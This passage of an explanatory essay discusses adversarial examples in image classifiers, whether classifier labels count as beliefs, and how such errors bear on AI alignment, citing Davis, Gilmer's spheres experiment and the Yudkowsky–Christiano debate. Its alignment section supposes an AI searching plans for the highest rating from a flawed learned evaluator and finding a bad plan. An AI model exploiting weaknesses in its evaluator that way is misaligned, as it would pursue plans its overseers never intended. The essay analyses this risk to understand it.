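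To decide which patterns to keep, he suggests that researchers sort them by type. Some may be collections of weak signals that are worth keeping because they are reliable when combined. Others mix a reliable cue with a fragile, useless part, and can be replaced by the reliable cue alone. He also suggests finding out which designs and settings produce which patterns, and testing for a pattern with very different methods. A pattern that keeps appearing is less likely to be an artefact, though the test is weaker if the methods are alike, since similar networks can share a fault. Some perturbations also slightly sway human viewers, which may be useful evidence here because a brain is very different from an artificial network.

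A pattern that passes these tests might be worth using in some settings but not others. A medical classifier on a closed system could use a sign of disease that people can't see, if the sign was reliable at every hospital. A service that strangers can attack would do better without such patterns.

Buckner tends to treat "non-robust" and "inscrutable to people" as the same thing, and his preprint, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, explicitly equates them. But an attacker might be able to reverse a faint texture that people can see, but not a pattern that nobody notices.

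The critic also has an answer that does not depend on where the patterns come from. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 post by Zack Davis on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that networks handle conflicting evidence badly, because they give a confident answer even when fine detail and overall shape point to different labels. Even if the grain is some evidence for "helicopter", the barrels and triggers are much better evidence for "rifle", and someone who understood rifles would know which to trust. This is probably the best form of the argument, but weighing cues wrongly is a lesser failure than having no concept of a rifle.

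### Labels and beliefs

The argument treats a label as if it were a belief about the picture. A person who believes that a photograph shows a helicopter expects to find rotor blades and would be puzzled by a trigger, but a bare classifier has no such expectations. It outputs the name with the highest score, and nothing else in the system can conflict with that label. Another commenter on Davis's post describes such a network as raw perception without reflective correction of errors, and asks what else anyone expected it to do.

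Zhou and Firestone's distinction between looking like something and appearing to be that thing supports the same conclusion. On this view the second premise is false, because the service's label "helicopter" did not mean what a person would mean by calling the rifles a helicopter.

If, as the defence holds, a wrong label isn't a mistaken belief, then a right label isn't a correct one, and the thousands of photographs that a classifier gets right don't show understanding either. The critic can then argue that the classifier lacks understanding without citing the altered photograph, since a panda labelled "panda" would be just as good an example.

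Human vision suggests that the labelling stage is the wrong place to look for understanding. Bowers and colleagues mention experiments in which people classify objects correctly while denying that they see them, so people can evidently sort objects without knowing what they are looking at. If an experimenter could fool only the part of a person's brain that does the sorting, the person might still understand what a rifle is.

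Vision-language models answer in sentences, so they are not restricted to a fixed list of labels, the limit Firestone offered as an excuse. Such a model can describe a picture as rifles with some grain over them, explain what a trigger does and retract an answer when asked to look again. Its errors can also reveal more than a classifier's, because its answers have to be consistent with each other. If it labels the picture "helicopter" and then describes a wooden stock, one of the two answers must be wrong.

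The distinction between knowing and doing still matters for these models. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies it to language models, and *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites evidence that the extra demands of a task can hide a model's abilities. It also cites Richard Shiffrin and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on the pitfalls of probing AI models with psychological methods. One pitfall is that good performance can mislead as easily as bad performance. People have written many explanations of how to recognise things, so a model trained on their texts can produce a sensible explanation even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

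A model's explanation is better evidence of understanding if it predicts what the model does next. If the stated reason for answering "rifle" is the barrel and stock, an experimenter can hide those parts and see whether the answer changes. The experimenter can then restore them and alter only the grain, which should make no difference. The models that answered that three-legged birds had two legs would have failed this kind of check if their explanation had been that they counted the legs.

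### What the errors might mean for AI alignment

Some researchers care about these errors mainly because of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human intentions and values. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem of misalignment". They argue that a classifier should give acceptable labels across an enormous space of possible pictures, and that researchers have not achieved this in over a decade. A general AI system should behave acceptably across an enormous space of pictures and texts, which may be harder still. They suspect that language models have the same weakness, and that vast numbers of gibberish texts would make a model predict any chosen next word.

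This is an analogy, and they did not measure anything about values. Their estimate of how many images a network classifies as a cat also depends heavily on the noise they started from. But the analogy relies only on the fact that a system can do well on ordinary inputs and badly on inputs that someone has searched for.

Davis explains why that could matter even if nobody attacks the system. Suppose an AI learns from examples to judge whether a plan is good, and is right about nearly every plan a person would think of. If it then searches a huge number of plans for the one with the highest rating, it may find a bad plan that it rates very highly, just as the attack on Google's service found a photograph of rifles that the service didn't label as guns.

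Davis uses an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues to show that a network can get near-perfect test results with a wrong concept. The network had to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, in a space with many dimensions. After a million training examples, it made no errors on 10 million test points. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, which lay inside the small sphere or outside the large one along most of its axes.

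A made-up case with 500 dimensions shows how this is possible. Let the classifier answer "small sphere" whenever

α₁x₁² + α₂x₂² + … + α₅₀₀x₅₀₀² < 1

The classifier is right about every point only if each α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. Suppose half of the 500 αs are 0.4 and the other half are 1.2, so that all of them are outside this range. For a random point on the small sphere, the squares of the coordinates add up to 1 and are spread almost evenly over the two halves, so the weighted total is close to 0.8 and the answer is right. On the large sphere the total is close to 1.35, which also gives the right answer. Fewer than one random point in a trillion would be misclassified. But a point on the small sphere that lies exactly along an axis with α = 1.2 gets a total of 1.2 and the wrong answer. A person might have noticed that there were only two distances from the centre. Nothing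 in the classifier corresponded to that idea, and ordinary testing would almost certainly not have shown that it was missing.

Davis contrasts this with a more hopeful observation by Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk. Image generators include nostrils when they produce faces, although a programmer who tried to write down everything about a face might forget them. Networks may therefore learn complicated human values without leaving out anything vital. But Grace's example concerns typical faces, while the danger Davis describes lies in extreme cases.

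In 2018, the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether training could remove such flaws. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to keep "weird squiggles" in what they learn, which a powerful intelligence could find and no realistic amount of computing power would remove. Christiano thought that classifying every perturbed image correctly just takes a larger network and more data, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

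Davis leans cautiously towards Christiano, mainly because of the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues. Attacks on robust networks changed what people saw, which suggests that those networks had learned boundaries closer to human ones. He also mentions an attack on an adversarially trained digit network. To turn a 9 into a 4 or a 7, the attack had to remove part of the 9's loop.

Later results partly support both sides. Larger networks trained on more data have become more robust, as Christiano predicted. But at the rate Bartoldson and colleagues estimated, reaching human performance on tiny photographs would take an impractical amount of computation, which is close to what Yudkowsky expected. The result of Reznik and colleagues may matter more for alignment. Their networks were robust to small changes to photographs, but their labels often differed from people's for pictures very unlike any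 photograph. A search for the highest-rated plan could easily lead to a plan that is similarly unlike familiar ones.

The commenter who complained about conflicting evidence also doubts that adversarial training can carry over to plans. For pictures, the trainer can limit the attacker to small changes and assume that they don't alter the right label. No such limit applies to what a powerful AI might do to the world, and a small change can turn a good plan into a disaster. People would have to judge the altered plans, which is slow, and their judgment may have weaknesses that a search could find.
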